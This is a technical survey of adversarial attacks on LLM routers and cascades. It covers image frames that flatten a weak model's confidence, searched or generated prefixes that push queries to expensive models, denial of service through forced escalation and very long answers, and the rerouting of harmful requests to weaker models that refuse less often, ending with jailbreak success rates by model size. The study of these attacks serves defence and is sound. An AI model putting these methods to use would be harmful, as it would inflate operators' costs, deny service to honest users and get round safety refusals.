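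Larger increases than those Sun and colleagues measured are possible, because their two-stage cascades already escalated between 37% and 67% of ordinary queries.

In the three-stage cascade, the increase in cost depended on which check was attacked. On SQuAD, attacking the first decision module raised the cost from 110.3 to 207.0, while attacking the second raised it to 242.2, as expected, since the most expensive model sits behind the second check. But the three-stage figures deserve less weight. With a random suffix on the harmful requests, the share reaching the largest model fell from 34% to 11.5%, yet the cost rose from 20.7 to 23.9, which is hard to explain unless the answers became much longer.

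### Attacking confidence through an image

The cascades of Sun and colleagues all use a separate scorer. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested cascades that rely on the weak model's own confidence or on agreement between its answers. These cascades answer multiple-choice questions about images. In the Forced Deferral Attack, the attacker shrinks the image slightly and puts a patterned frame around it, leaving the question unchanged. The attacker computes the frame once and reuses it on every image.

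The attack is meant for arbitrage, so the strong model must still be able to read the image. The attacker therefore confines the pattern to a frame around the edge. While making the frame, the attacker can inspect the weak model or a related one, but doesn't know which confidence measure the cascade uses or what threshold the operator has set.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by attacking a property that all the confidence measures depend on, which is how concentrated the model's token probabilities are. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If nearly all the probability falls on one token, the answer token has a high probability, inverse perplexity is high and repeated samples tend to agree. If the probability is spread out, all three measures fall.

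The frame is meant to spread probability more evenly across the tokens while keeping their ranking. Dividing all the scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities does this. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, dividing their scores by 2 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The first token is still the more likely, but its probability is now below a threshold of 0.8. Liu and colleagues record the weak model's answer to the original image, compute the flattened distribution for each token of that answer, and adjust the frame until the model's distributions on the framed image match the flattened ones.

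Liu and colleagues also tried a frame that pushes the model towards a uniform distribution, much as Hong and colleagues had done. On the MMBench dataset, in a cascade set to escalate 10% of ordinary queries by answer probability, accuracy was 73% with this frame, 90% with the flattened version and 74% without any attack. Liu and colleagues argue that a uniform target discards information about which answers the model rated as plausible and can spoil the strong model's answer. A simpler explanation is that the uniform frame failed to escalate many queries, since accuracy stayed close to that of the normal cascade and the strong model received an intact image inside a frame in either case. They don't report escalation rates for this comparison, so it can't show which explanation is right.

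The table shows average confidence on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, before and after the attack. The weak models are Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Confidence measure | Gemma, normal → attacked | Qwen, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

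The probability of the answer token fell the most. The model always chose its most likely token, so a probability of 0.04 means that the probability was spread over at least 25 tokens, far more than the number of answer options in a typical question. Flattening spreads probability this widely because a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and each unlikely one gains a little.

Agreement seems to have fallen less, but this is partly because of how Liu and colleagues calculate it. They include each answer's comparison with itself, which always gives 1, so five answers with no words in common still score 0.2. Without these comparisons, Qwen's agreement fell from 0.35 to 0.05, meaning its five answers to the same question had almost no words in common.

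These drops made the cascades escalate nearly every query under most settings, even when the operator had set them to escalate only a few. Liu and colleagues also tried blurring the image for comparison, which hardly changed the escalation rate, so the effect came from the particular pattern in the frame. They don't report costs.

The user also got better answers. In the Gemma cascade set to escalate 10% of queries based on answer probability, the attack raised accuracy from 74% to 90% on MMBench, from 40% to 55% on MMMU and from 75% to 87% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Sun and colleagues' suffixes made the final answers worse even though they sent more queries to the strong model, so they would be more useful for sabotage than for arbitrage.

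All of this required editing the image. An attacker can adjust each pixel's colour by tiny amounts and calculate which adjustments help, whereas text can only change by whole tokens. The results show that token probabilities and agreement are fragile signals, but they don't show that text alone can suppress them as much.

Liu and colleagues ran one test that a prompt-only attacker could repeat. They left the image unchanged and put an instruction before the question telling the model to challenge its first choice. Escalation rose only moderately and stayed well below the level reached with the frame. But they wrote this single instruction by hand and did not optimise it, so a search for better wording might raise escalation further. Coalson and colleagues showed that substituting words can lower a model's confidence, although they tested small classifiers choosing between two or three labels,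 not models that write their answers.

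## Attacks on routers that choose before any model answers

A router is a simpler target than a cascade because it chooses a model with a single classifier that reads only the query. An attacker who makes an easy question look hard to that classifier will reach the strong model. In a cascade, a convincing answer from the weak model can still stop the escalation.

### One score and one threshold

Shafran and colleagues studied routers that choose between two models. Such a router computes a score S(x) for how difficult the query x looks and compares it with a threshold t:

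**strong model if S(x) ≥ t, weak model otherwise**

In these routers, a high score sends the query to the strong model, whereas in the cascades described earlier a high score lets the query stop at the weak one. The attacker's text therefore has to raise the score to the threshold to reach the strong model.

Most of the experiments use four routers from the RouteLLM project, which score queries in different ways:

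- The similarity router looks up past queries that resemble the new one and checks which model people preferred on them.
- The matrix-factorisation router represents queries and models as lists of numbers and combines them to predict how well each model will do.
- The BERT router is a small text classifier that predicts which model will give the better answer.
- The LLM router is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model that rates the query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

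How much an attacker must raise a router's score varies widely between routers. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the similarity router, its scores rose by only 1.6 percentage points on average, yet 90% of the school maths questions that normally went to the weak model moved to the strong one. A similar attack on the matrix-factorisation router moved 99% of such questions and raised the scores by 87 points. The similarity router gives nearly every prompt the same score. Its median score was between 0.221 and 0.229 on four very different sets of prompts, so a small increase moves many queries over the threshold.

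### The same text in front of every question

Shafran and colleagues first demonstrated the attack in January 2025. Their search starts with a string of meaningless tokens, tries replacements for one token at a time and keeps whichever raises the router's score most. They call the search white-box, but it uses only the scores, so Zhang and colleagues class it as grey-box.

Shafran and colleagues mostly ran the search once, on an empty query, and put the resulting text in front of every question, though an attacker could repeat the search for each question. The search took at most about half an hour on one graphics processor. In most cases the combined score was high enough for the attack to work, even though adding a real question often lowered the score that the text had reached alone.

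They tested the text on 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, with thresholds meant to send half of ordinary queries to the strong model. The table shows the upgrade rate, the share of queries normally sent to the weak model that moved to the strong one. The first figure in each cell is for text found by the search and the second is for randomly chosen tokens.

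| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% / 97% | 90% / 49% | 98% / 58% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% / 33% | 78% / 6% | 100% / 34% |
| BERT | 100% / 62% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 37% |
| LLM | 73% / 38% | 95% / 68% | 94% / 41% |

The search text moved 94% of these queries on average, compared with 45% for random tokens. Much of the effect therefore needs no search, as with the cascades of Sun and colleagues, although the search accounts for nearly all of it on the BERT and matrix-factorisation routers with MMLU. The search text never moved a query from the strong model to the weak one, so the attacker could add it to every query without knowing where the router would otherwise have sent it.

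Telling the router that a question was difficult worked badly. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions on the matrix-factorisation router, and with all four, every maths problem that had been going to the strong model went to the weak one instead. On the BERT router, however, one of them moved at least 98% of queries up to the strong model. Most of these routers only classify text and don't follow instructions as a language model might, so it is hard to guess how the wording will affect the score.

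Routers can also fail without any attacker. When Shafran and colleagues set the routers' thresholds using ordinary chatbot conversations, about 98% of the MMLU and GSM8K questions went to the strong model. They had to recalibrate on each benchmark so that the weak model received questions an attack could redirect.

### Better answers for the attacker

If the attacker wants arbitrage, the added text must not make the answer worse. Shafran and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. On the maths problems, the attack raised accuracy from 44–50%, depending on the router, to 63–67%. It made little difference on MMLU, where the two models are almost equally good.

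However, the maths gain is slightly too large. Shafran and colleagues put the strong model's own accuracy on GSM8K at 57%, and sending it more questions shouldn't take the system above that. The figures may come from different samples of questions. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that accuracy does rise.

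The models sometimes remarked that part of the question was a jumble of characters but answered it anyway, and they very rarely refused. An attacker targeting a router, unlike one targeting the cascades of Sun and colleagues, has no reason to spoil the weak model's answer.

### Routers the attacker can't inspect

To test transfer, Shafran and colleagues made the text on one of the four routers and used it on the other three. The average upgrade rate fell from 94% to 70%. On MMLU it was 57%, ranging from 16% to 82% across pairs of routers, so a single attempt could easily fail. The LLM router was the easiest to attack this way on MMLU, on average, with upgrade rates of 74% to 81%, although Shafran and colleagues describe it as the hardest and suggest that its complexity protects it.

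They also tried 40 of these texts on the MT-Bench questions with three commercial routers. The results differed widely:

- Unify normally sent 49% of the questions to GPT-4o and the rest to Mixtral. The upgrade rate was between 79% and 91%, depending on which open-source router the text came from, and the bill rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to Llama-3-70b. Nine of the 40 texts moved all of them to GPT-4o, which raised the bill from 3 cents to 25, and the other 31 had no effect.
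- NotDiamond already sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o. The upgrade rate was between 15% and 21%, and a few questions moved the other way.

On OpenRouter, an attacker who picked one text at random would have failed about three times in four, but one who could see which model answered could try several texts and keep using the one that worked. The strong model already handled half of Unify's traffic, so the bill for that traffic could at most have roughly doubled, while OpenRouter's could have grown far more.

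These tests date from about November 2024, and the companies may have changed their routers since. Shafran and colleagues couldn't explain why OpenRouter reacted so differently to texts made the same way.

### Text that looks more ordinary

Strings of unrelated tokens are easy to detect by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. It is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. For text made to attack the similarity router, Shafran and colleagues found a perplexity threshold that flagged 97% of the attacked maths questions and only 3% of the normal ones. If attackers had to use such text, a filter that takes little compute would stop most of them.

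Shafran and colleagues then changed the search so that it also kept the text's perplexity close to that of ordinary questions. The same limit now caught none of the attacked questions in their example, although text can pass this filter without making sense. The change lowered the upgrade rate on some routers, from 98% to 70% for the similarity router on maths and from 100% to 66% for the BERT router on MMLU, but barely affected the matrix-factorisation router.

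Later work produced readable attack text. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined attacks on a router's training data and on the finished router. For the black-box attack on a finished router, they scored many queries with several routers on their own machines and selected those very likely to go to the strong model. These queries tended to be long and formally structured. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn these features into generic opening sentences that could precede any question.

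With these openings, the LLM router sent 69% of simple queries to the strong model, the matrix-factorisation router 37% and the similarity router 30%. Lin and colleagues also ran a white-box search on the LLM router, using its gradients to estimate how each token affects the score. This search reached 76.5% in their results table but 72.77% in their introduction.

Zhang and colleagues later compared searched tokens with openings written by a language model. On the maths problems, the tokens raised average perplexity from 39 to 113, while the openings raised it only to 44, which makes them harder to detect by perplexity. However, the openings added about 250 characters to questions that averaged 334, so they are easier to detect by length.

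Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without trained parameters, such as the similarity router, are the most robust. The other experiments don't support this for attacks at query time. Shafran and colleagues moved at least 90% of the relevant queries on that router. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the generated-openings method on the maths problems, it moved 79% on the similarity router and only 41% on the LLM router. The similarity router's scores lie so close together that a small difference in the threshold could explain much of the disagreement.

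Researchers also still use search to find the text they add. In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) optimise a suffix, placed after the question, to send queries to expensive models. Shafran and colleagues had earlier compared adding text before and after the question. They found similar upgrade rates on most routers, with a modest advantage for text at the front on MMLU.

### Pushing queries up and pushing them down

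In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues distinguished three goals that an attacker might have. In cost escalation, the attacker gets the router to send simple queries to the stronger model. In quality hijacking, the attacker gets it to send difficult queries to the weaker model so that the answers get worse. In safety bypass, the attacker gets it to send harmful requests to a model that refuses less reliably. Quality hijacking and safety bypass both divert queries from a stronger model to a weaker one.

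They tested the four RouteLLM routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, and set each router's threshold so that each model normally received half the queries. For the first two goals, the table gives results on the maths problems. For safety bypass, they used 50 harmful requests, each in a direct form and in four jailbreak versions. Every figure is the share of queries that moved in the intended direction, first with searched tokens and then with openings written by a language model.

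| Router | Cost escalation | Quality hijacking | Safety bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99% / 90% | 74% / 39% | 23% / 14% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% / 63% | 95% / 77% | 92% / 63% |
| Similarity | 90% / 79% | 71% / 18% | 45% / 10% |
| LLM | 86% / 41% | 10% / 30% | 9% / 36% |

Attackers can push queries to the strong model more easily than to the weak one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any added text, especially strange text, makes a query look more complex. They found that in the LLM router's internal representations, simple questions with added text lay closer to complex questions than to other simple ones. An attacker who wants the weak model has to overcome this effect. On MMLU, tokens found by a search meant to send more queries to the weak model instead cut its share on the LLM router from 50% to 32.5%.

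Shafran and colleagues had seen the same thing when they reversed their own search. On the matrix-factorisation router, the reversed search sent between 67% and 78% of the relevant queries to the weak model. On the LLM router, it sent at most 5% of them there and moved between 21% and 55% of the weak model's queries to the strong model.

The damage follows the routing quite closely. On the matrix-factorisation router, quality hijacking cut the maths score from 38 to 15, close to the weak model's 14. Safety bypass raised the share of prompts that got a harmful answer from 43% to 73%, compared with 76% for the weak model alone. On the LLM router, the same searched tokens left the share of harmful answers almost unchanged, so the matrix-factorisation router's failure, though serious, doesn't represent routers in general.

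The results for generated openings are meant to represent the "box-free" attacker, but Zhang and colleagues used the four target routers to choose the complex queries from which GPT-4o wrote the openings. An attacker without access to those routers might do worse.

### Counting a rerouted query

Success rates from these papers aren't directly comparable. Suppose an attacker has 100 simple questions, and the router normally sends 40 of them to the strong model. When the attacker adds text to the questions, the router sends 70 to the strong model, including the original 40.

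Lin and colleagues would report a success rate of 70%, because they count every simple question that reaches the strong model under attack, including those that would have gone there anyway. An attack with no effect would therefore score 40%. Shafran and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, would report 50%, because the attack moved 30 of the 60 questions normally sent to the weak model. An operator watching the traffic would see the strong model's share rise by 30 percentage points.

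Lin and colleagues also report the average rise in the score, which this problem doesn't affect. Generated openings raised the score by an average of 40 percentage points on the LLM router and 15 on the similarity router, so they did have an effect. But the size of the rise is a poor guide to how many queries cross the threshold, as the earlier results for the similarity router showed.

The upgrade rate can also mislead, because it covers only the questions that normally go to the weak model. For NotDiamond, that was about 13 of the 72 questions, so an upgrade rate of up to 21% meant that at most three moved to the strong model. Downgrades of 1% to 3% among the other 59 reduced the net gain to one or two questions. Shafran and colleagues describe the attack on NotDiamond as still effective, but it would barely raise the victim's bill.

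The attack's effect also depends on the router's threshold. Shafran et al. and Zhang et al. set the open-source routers to send about half the queries to each model. An operator who wants to send only 10% to the strong model needs a higher threshold, so the added text would have to raise most queries' scores further to reach it. The attack might then move fewer queries, but each one would raise the bill by a larger percentage.

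### From a router to a cascade

The upgrade rate also allows a rough comparison with the two-stage cascade of Sun and colleagues. If their attack never stopped a query from escalating, its upgrade rate on their five datasets ranged from 68% on AG News to 84% on SQuAD. If it did stop some, the true rates are higher. White-box attacks on routers had upgrade rates of 73% to 100%. This suggests that judging an answer gives a cascade only modest protection, though the models, questions and search methods all differ.

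How well the router attack transfers to a cascade depends on the cascade's decision module. A separate scorer such as DistilBERT resembles the BERT router, but it also reads the weak model's answer, which the attacker can influence but not write directly. Attack text made in advance on an empty query therefore has to work alongside many different answers.

Text that works on a router may have little effect on a cascade that relies on the weak model's own confidence instead, since the models Shafran and colleagues used mostly answered as if the added text weren't there. However, the researchers checked only the answers, not the models' probabilities.

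In a cascade, an attacker needs more than a low difficulty score to keep a query at the weak model, because the decision module must also accept the weak model's answer. Strange text probably makes this harder too, since random suffixes made Sun and colleagues' cascade escalate more often.

An attack that sends every query to the strong model costs the operator slightly less on a router than in a cascade, because the operator doesn't also pay for rejected answers from the weak model.

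## From a larger bill to a denial of service

Forced escalation makes a cascade cost at most slightly more than using the strong model for every query. That limit on cost doesn't protect other users, because an operator who expects the weak stage to answer most queries runs fewer machines for the strong model. An attacker who forces escalations can use up that capacity and leave honest users waiting.

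### Money and availability

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of common security risks. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) distinguishes denial of service, which makes a system slow or unresponsive, from "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up charges that the operator can't sustain. Every user may still get a quick answer during a denial of wallet.

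Operators can partly choose whether an attack raises their bill or slows their service. If they add machines automatically as demand grows, the bill rises and users notice little. With a fixed number of machines, users have to wait, but the bill hardly changes because a busy machine costs about as much as an idle one.

An attacker can deny service even when the operator rents the strong model by the token from a provider with far more capacity than one attack can fill. The provider may limit how much each customer can use per minute, and all of the operator's users share that allowance. Once an attacker has used it up, the provider also refuses the escalations of honest users.

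### Valid requests that take too much work

An application-layer denial of service makes a service unusable by sending valid requests that take a lot of computing resources to process, whereas a network flood fills the connection with traffic. Crosby and Wallach described one form in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003). Many programs use algorithms that are fast on typical inputs but slow on the worst ones, which an attacker can supply deliberately.

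One of their examples is the hash table, which sorts items into buckets so that a program can find an item by searching a single bucket. Ordinary items spread evenly across the buckets. If an attacker chooses 10,000 items that all belong in the same bucket, the program must compare each new item with all the earlier ones. That takes about 50 million comparisons, instead of the roughly 10,000 needed for ordinary items.

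A cascade also does little work on typical inputs and more on the worst ones, but the increase is much smaller. The hash table does about 5,000 times its normal work in the worst case, while a cascade that normally escalates a tenth of its queries always does less than ten times its normal work.

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with "sponge examples", inputs chosen to make a network use as much time and energy as possible. They packed more tokens into a sentence, which increased the work in a component that connects a model's input to its output. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that this work is now mostly of historical interest because most current language models don't have that component. Later attacks try to make the model's answer longer instead.

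### How few queries fill the strong model's pool

Sun and colleagues write that forced escalation, at scale, "can resemble an application-layer denial-of-service". They measured the cost and time of the attacked queries but not the effect on other users' queries.

Other users suffer only if their queries share strong-model machines with the attacker's and those machines have little spare capacity. The attacker also has to stay within the operator's usage limits, which is much easier if the limits apply to the number of requests rather than the amount of work each one causes.

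In an invented example, a cascade receives 100 honest queries a second and escalates 42% of them, the normal rate for Sun and colleagues' cascade on SQuAD. The strong model can process 60 queries a second, so honest escalations take up 42 of those, leaving capacity for 18 more.

If ordinary traffic grows, 42% of the extra queries escalate, so filling the pool takes about 43 extra queries a second (18 ÷ 0.42). If the extra queries carry an attack that escalates 91% of them, it takes about 20 (18 ÷ 0.91). Forcing escalation therefore roughly halves the number of queries a saboteur needs.

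Delays grow before the pool is full. The simplest model of a queue assumes one machine, arrivals at random moments and processing times that vary at random. The mean time from a query's arrival to its answer is then

**mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)**

with both rates in queries per second. Honest traffic alone gives 1 ÷ (60 − 42), or 0.056 seconds. Fifteen attack queries a second add 13.65 escalations, which raises the mean to 1 ÷ (60 − 55.65), or 0.23 seconds. That is about four times as long.

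| Extra queries per second | Mean time if they are ordinary | Mean time if they carry the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 ms | 56 ms |
| 10 | 72 ms | 112 ms |
| 15 | 85 ms | 230 ms |
| 19 | 100 ms | 1,408 ms |
| 20 | 104 ms | The queue grows without limit |

Real delays would look different because of batching. A graphics processor works on many answers at once, adding a token to each in turn. An extra request in a half-empty batch slows the others only a little, so 15 attack queries a second might go almost unnoticed. Once the batch fills the machine's memory, new requests have to wait and the delay climbs steeply. Batching increases how many queries the pool can finish per second, but the pool still falls behind when more than that arrive. The threshold of 20 queries is therefore a better guide than the fourfold delay.

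The more a cascade saves by escalating few queries, the more an attacker gains by forcing escalation. Suppose the cascade normally escalates only 10% of its queries, and the operator has bought enough capacity to keep the strong model's machines 70% busy, as in the first example. The strong model can then handle about 14 queries a second, and honest traffic sends it 10. Using up the remaining capacity still takes about 43 extra ordinary queries a second, but fewer than five attack queries a second if 91% of them escalate. Whether an attack could reach 91% on such a cascade is unknown, because the two-stage cascades that Sun and colleagues attacked in detail already escalated at least 37% of ordinary queries.

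If the operator instead sent everything to the strong model and kept the machines equally busy, an attacker would need 43 extra queries a second, the same as with ordinary traffic. A cascade under attack can therefore be much easier to overload than the strong model alone, although it can't be much more expensive. The operator can avoid this by keeping more strong-model capacity, but that gives up part of the cascade's saving.

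### Making the strong model write more

An attacker can also make each answer longer. A language model reads the whole prompt in one pass, then runs again for every token it writes. It keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the key-value cache. A long answer therefore takes computing time and a growing share of the memory that other answers in the batch need.

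The model stops writing when it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit set by the operator. Dong and colleagues searched for prompts that make the end marker improbable at every position. They had full access to the 13 open models they tested, which had up to 30 billion parameters. These prompts made the answers roughly 2 to 13 times longer, and the answers reached at least 90% of the length limit. On the six models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, answers to ordinary prompts used at most 40% of the limit.

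The length limit caps this attack, much as the normal escalation rate caps forced escalation. If ordinary answers average 400 tokens and the limit is 4,000, an attacker can get answers at most ten times as long as the average. That is far more than the factor of about two in the queueing example, and many services allow much longer answers.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, lengthens a model's answers without access to its internals. The attacker sends prompts to a service and observes only how long the answers are. A search procedure represents each prompt as a short list of numbers, turns the numbers into words using an open model's vocabulary, and moves towards the prompts that got the longest answers. After the search, the attacker sends the finished prompts at a slow, steady rate.

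Li and colleagues tried the search on eight models in the summer of 2025, aiming for answers of at least 4,096 tokens. They put the cost of the search at about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for an OpenAI model.

Prompts made for one DeepSeek model worked fairly well on others with the same fine-tuning data but transferred badly to unrelated models, where most answers stayed below 800 tokens. An attacker targeting a cascade would therefore need to search for prompts on the cascade's strong model or a closely related one.

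### A service at 1% of its speed

Li and colleagues report that their attack can cut a service's throughput to about 1% of normal and make the first token of an answer take up to 100 times as long to appear. The attacker sends no more than ten requests a minute, which the researchers describe as a typical limit on commercial services.

The abstract gives the throughput figure right after mentioning commercial services, but those services received only a few trial queries. Li and colleagues ran the stress tests on private and university servers, and they call the test a "simulated deployment" in their conference slides.

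In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model running on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards from 2018 received ten attack prompts a minute. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so about 40 answers were soon in progress at once. After about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the most heavily loaded card ran out of memory and many requests failed. The server partly recovered but stayed slow until the next crash.

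We can infer little about large services from this test. When Li and colleagues capped every answer at 256 tokens, the server still slowed down significantly. Ten such answers a minute is only about 43 tokens a second, so ten ordinary users each asking one question a minute might have overloaded it too. A limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference compared with no limit, and only a limit of 128 kept the service stable.

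They also attacked a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend accelerators with 64 gigabytes of memory each, which is much closer to commercial hardware. The software handled requests in order of arrival, and the service eventually collapsed. A scheduler that made each request give up its place after a fixed number of tokens prevented the collapse, but it slowed legitimate requests for long answers. The harm from long answers therefore depends on the scheduler as well as the model.

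The 1% figure is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to a server with 16 Ascend accelerators in their introduction, but describe one with eight in their evaluation. They define throughput as output tokens per second without saying whether they mean each request or the whole server. If 80 unfinished answers share a machine equally, each gets about 1% of the machine's total speed, even when it is running at its full rate. Users would wait longer in either case, but slow individual answers don't mean that the server is doing less work overall.

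### Extra work inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an attacker another way to use up tokens. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar and colleagues planted decoy problems in web content that a model reads while answering someone else's question. The model works through the decoy and can still answer correctly, so the user sees only a delay. This suits the third-party attacker, who never sends a query. OWASP's *LLM04*, an older entry on denial of service, describes a similar scenario in which text on a web page makes a research tool request many more pages.

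Li and colleagues compared their attack with a baseline modelled on OverThink. The baseline worked on some models but often failed on others, including DeepSeek R1. However, it consisted of 20 hard, open-ended questions written by GPT-4o and sent directly to the model, whereas OverThink hides a decoy in a document. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well OverThink itself works. Research on attacks like these is still new. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Yuanhe Zhang and ten co-authors try to map what they call an "emerging area".

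### Path and length together

Forced escalation and longer answers multiply each other's effect, because the strong model's long answers use its capacity only when a query reaches it. The average load that a query puts on the strong model is

**strong-model tokens per query = escalation rate × length of the strong model's answer**

In the queueing example, suppose the strong model's answers normally average 400 tokens. The strong model then generates an average of 0.42 × 400, or 168, tokens per ordinary query. If an attack raises the escalation rate to 91% and the answer length to 4,000 tokens, the strong model generates an average of 3,640 tokens per attack query, about 22 times as many.

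The pool can serve 60 ordinary answers a second, or 24,000 tokens a second, of which honest users take 16,800. The table shows how many extra queries use up the remaining 7,200. The last column assumes the operator limits each account to ten queries a minute.

| Extra queries | Strong-model tokens per query | Queries per second that fill the pool | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 168 | 43 | 258 |
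| Forced escalation only | 364 | 20 | 119 |
| Long answers only | 1,680 | 4.3 | 26 |
| Both | 3,640 | 2.0 | 12 |

A limit on requests restricts all four kinds of traffic equally, so it is least effective against queries that each require a lot of computation. These figures probably understate the damage from long answers, because an answer takes up more memory as the model writes it.

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured the combination on a cascade. When Sun and colleagues searched for text that raises the cost, they rewarded decisions to escalate and ignored the length of the answer. Li and colleagues attacked single models.

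There are reasons to expect that one prompt can both mislead the decision module and keep the strong model writing, though the two effects could be hard to combine. Random text already made Sun and colleagues' cascade escalate more often, so a strange prompt that makes the strong model ramble may well also make the weak model's answer fail the decision module's check. An attacker who searches for the longest answer from a whole cascade would also favour prompts that reach whichever model writes more. If the weak model rambles, though, the decision module may accept its answer, and the attack then uses up only the weak model's capacity.

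### What honest users get when the pool is full

Suppose the attacker in the queueing example sends 30 forced-escalation queries a second, each with an answer of normal length. About 69 queries a second then reach the strong model, which can finish only 60. The operator has to decide how to handle the roughly nine extra queries that arrive each second.

Overloading the strong model does not affect the 58 honest queries a second that stop at the weak stage, as long as the weak model runs on separate machines. Instead of affecting everyone, as it would if the operator used the strong model alone, the overload affects people with hard questions and people for whom the decision module wrongly rejects a good answer from the weak model.

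If the operator handles escalated queries in order of arrival, the queue grows by about nine queries every second. After one minute a new escalation waits about 9 seconds, and after ten minutes about 90 seconds. Nobody gets a worse answer, but some users will give up and ask again. Each repeated question runs the weak model again and may add another query to the queue.

The operator can instead refuse the escalations that the pool can't handle. If it picks them at random, it turns away about 13% of escalations, including five or six a second from honest users. The remaining users get their answers with little extra delay. The operator can't refuse these queries when they arrive, because it doesn't know which ones will escalate. It therefore pays for the weak model's answer and then sends the user an error message.

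The weak model has already answered, so the operator could send that answer. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends that systems "degrade gracefully under heavy load", and a cascade is unusually well suited to this. But the decision module has just judged the weak model's answer inadequate. Unless the operator labels such answers, users can't tell them from good ones, and an attacker can lower the accuracy of other people's answers by filling the pool.

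This policy also removes a safeguard. If the cascade normally escalates some harmful requests to a strong model that refuses them, an attacker could fill the pool first and then get an answer from the weak model.

| When the pool is full | What happens to honest users whose queries escalate | What happens to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | They all wait, for longer and longer | Repeated questions add to the load |
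| Refuse | Some get an error, and the rest get a strong answer quickly | Pays for weak answers that nobody receives |
| Answer with the weak model | Some get a rejected answer, perhaps without knowing it | Spending stays under control, but errors are harder to notice |

Queueing makes the attack easiest to see, because everyone who needs the strong model notices the delay. A shop's chatbot might reasonably fall back on the weak model if it tells the customer, but a service that answers medical questions would do better to refuse or queue.

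### Filters that turn honest users away

An attacker can also deny service without filling any pool, by making a safety filter reject legitimate requests. Many services run a small classifier on each prompt or answer and refuse whatever it flags. The classifier checks each request separately, so strange text in the attacker's own query blocks only that query. To block other people's requests, the attacker has to get the text into them, for instance through a web page, a shared document or a widely copied prompt template.

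The attacker's text can be harmless as long as it pushes the filter's score over a threshold, just as an adversarial suffix does with a decision module's score. Adding machines doesn't help against this attack, and a more cautious filter makes it easier because the attacker doesn't have to raise the score as much.

The effect on a cascade depends on where the refusal happens. A filter in front of the weak stage blocks the request completely. If the weak model refuses, the decision module may accept the refusal as a proper answer, and the user gets nothing useful. If the module rejects the refusal, the strong model may still help, but the attacker has forced an escalation.

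### Real outages and the OWASP category

The research on cascades documents no real outage traced to forced escalation. Sun and colleagues raise denial of service only as a possible consequence. Li and colleagues report server crashes, but they had permission to attack those servers, and the crashes involved long answers from single models rather than cascades.

This kind of outage could be hard to identify as an attack, because every request is valid, the strong model works as intended, and the traffic may look like an unusually large number of difficult questions. The operator would have to compare the escalation rates of individual accounts, and even a high rate wouldn't prove an attack.

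OWASP's current category for these attacks is LLM06:2026, Unbounded Consumption. It covers excessive and uncontrolled use of a model that disrupts a service, causes unsustainable costs or lets an attacker copy the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The category rose from tenth to sixth place in the August 2026 edition. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs involved.

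The higher rank isn't evidence that forced escalation has caused outages. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes account for three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents for the rest. The category covers stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as well as crafted prompts. According to Invicti, OWASP now emphasizes cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can cause expensive computation at almost no cost, and no longer considers it sufficient to limit the number of requests.

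## Keeping a harmful request at the weaker model

An attacker who wants content that the strong model would refuse needs an early exit at the weak stage, where a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse) may be more likely to work. The cascade helps such an attacker only if four things are true:

- The weak stage refuses less reliably than the strong model.
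- A prompt can make the weak stage comply.
- The decision module accepts the harmful answer.
- Nothing else checks the answer before the user sees it.

An attack on a router doesn't depend on the third condition.

### Are smaller models easier to jailbreak?

Smaller models are often easier to jailbreak, but size does not reliably predict which of two models is more vulnerable. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often seven of the models gave a harmful answer.

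| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% |
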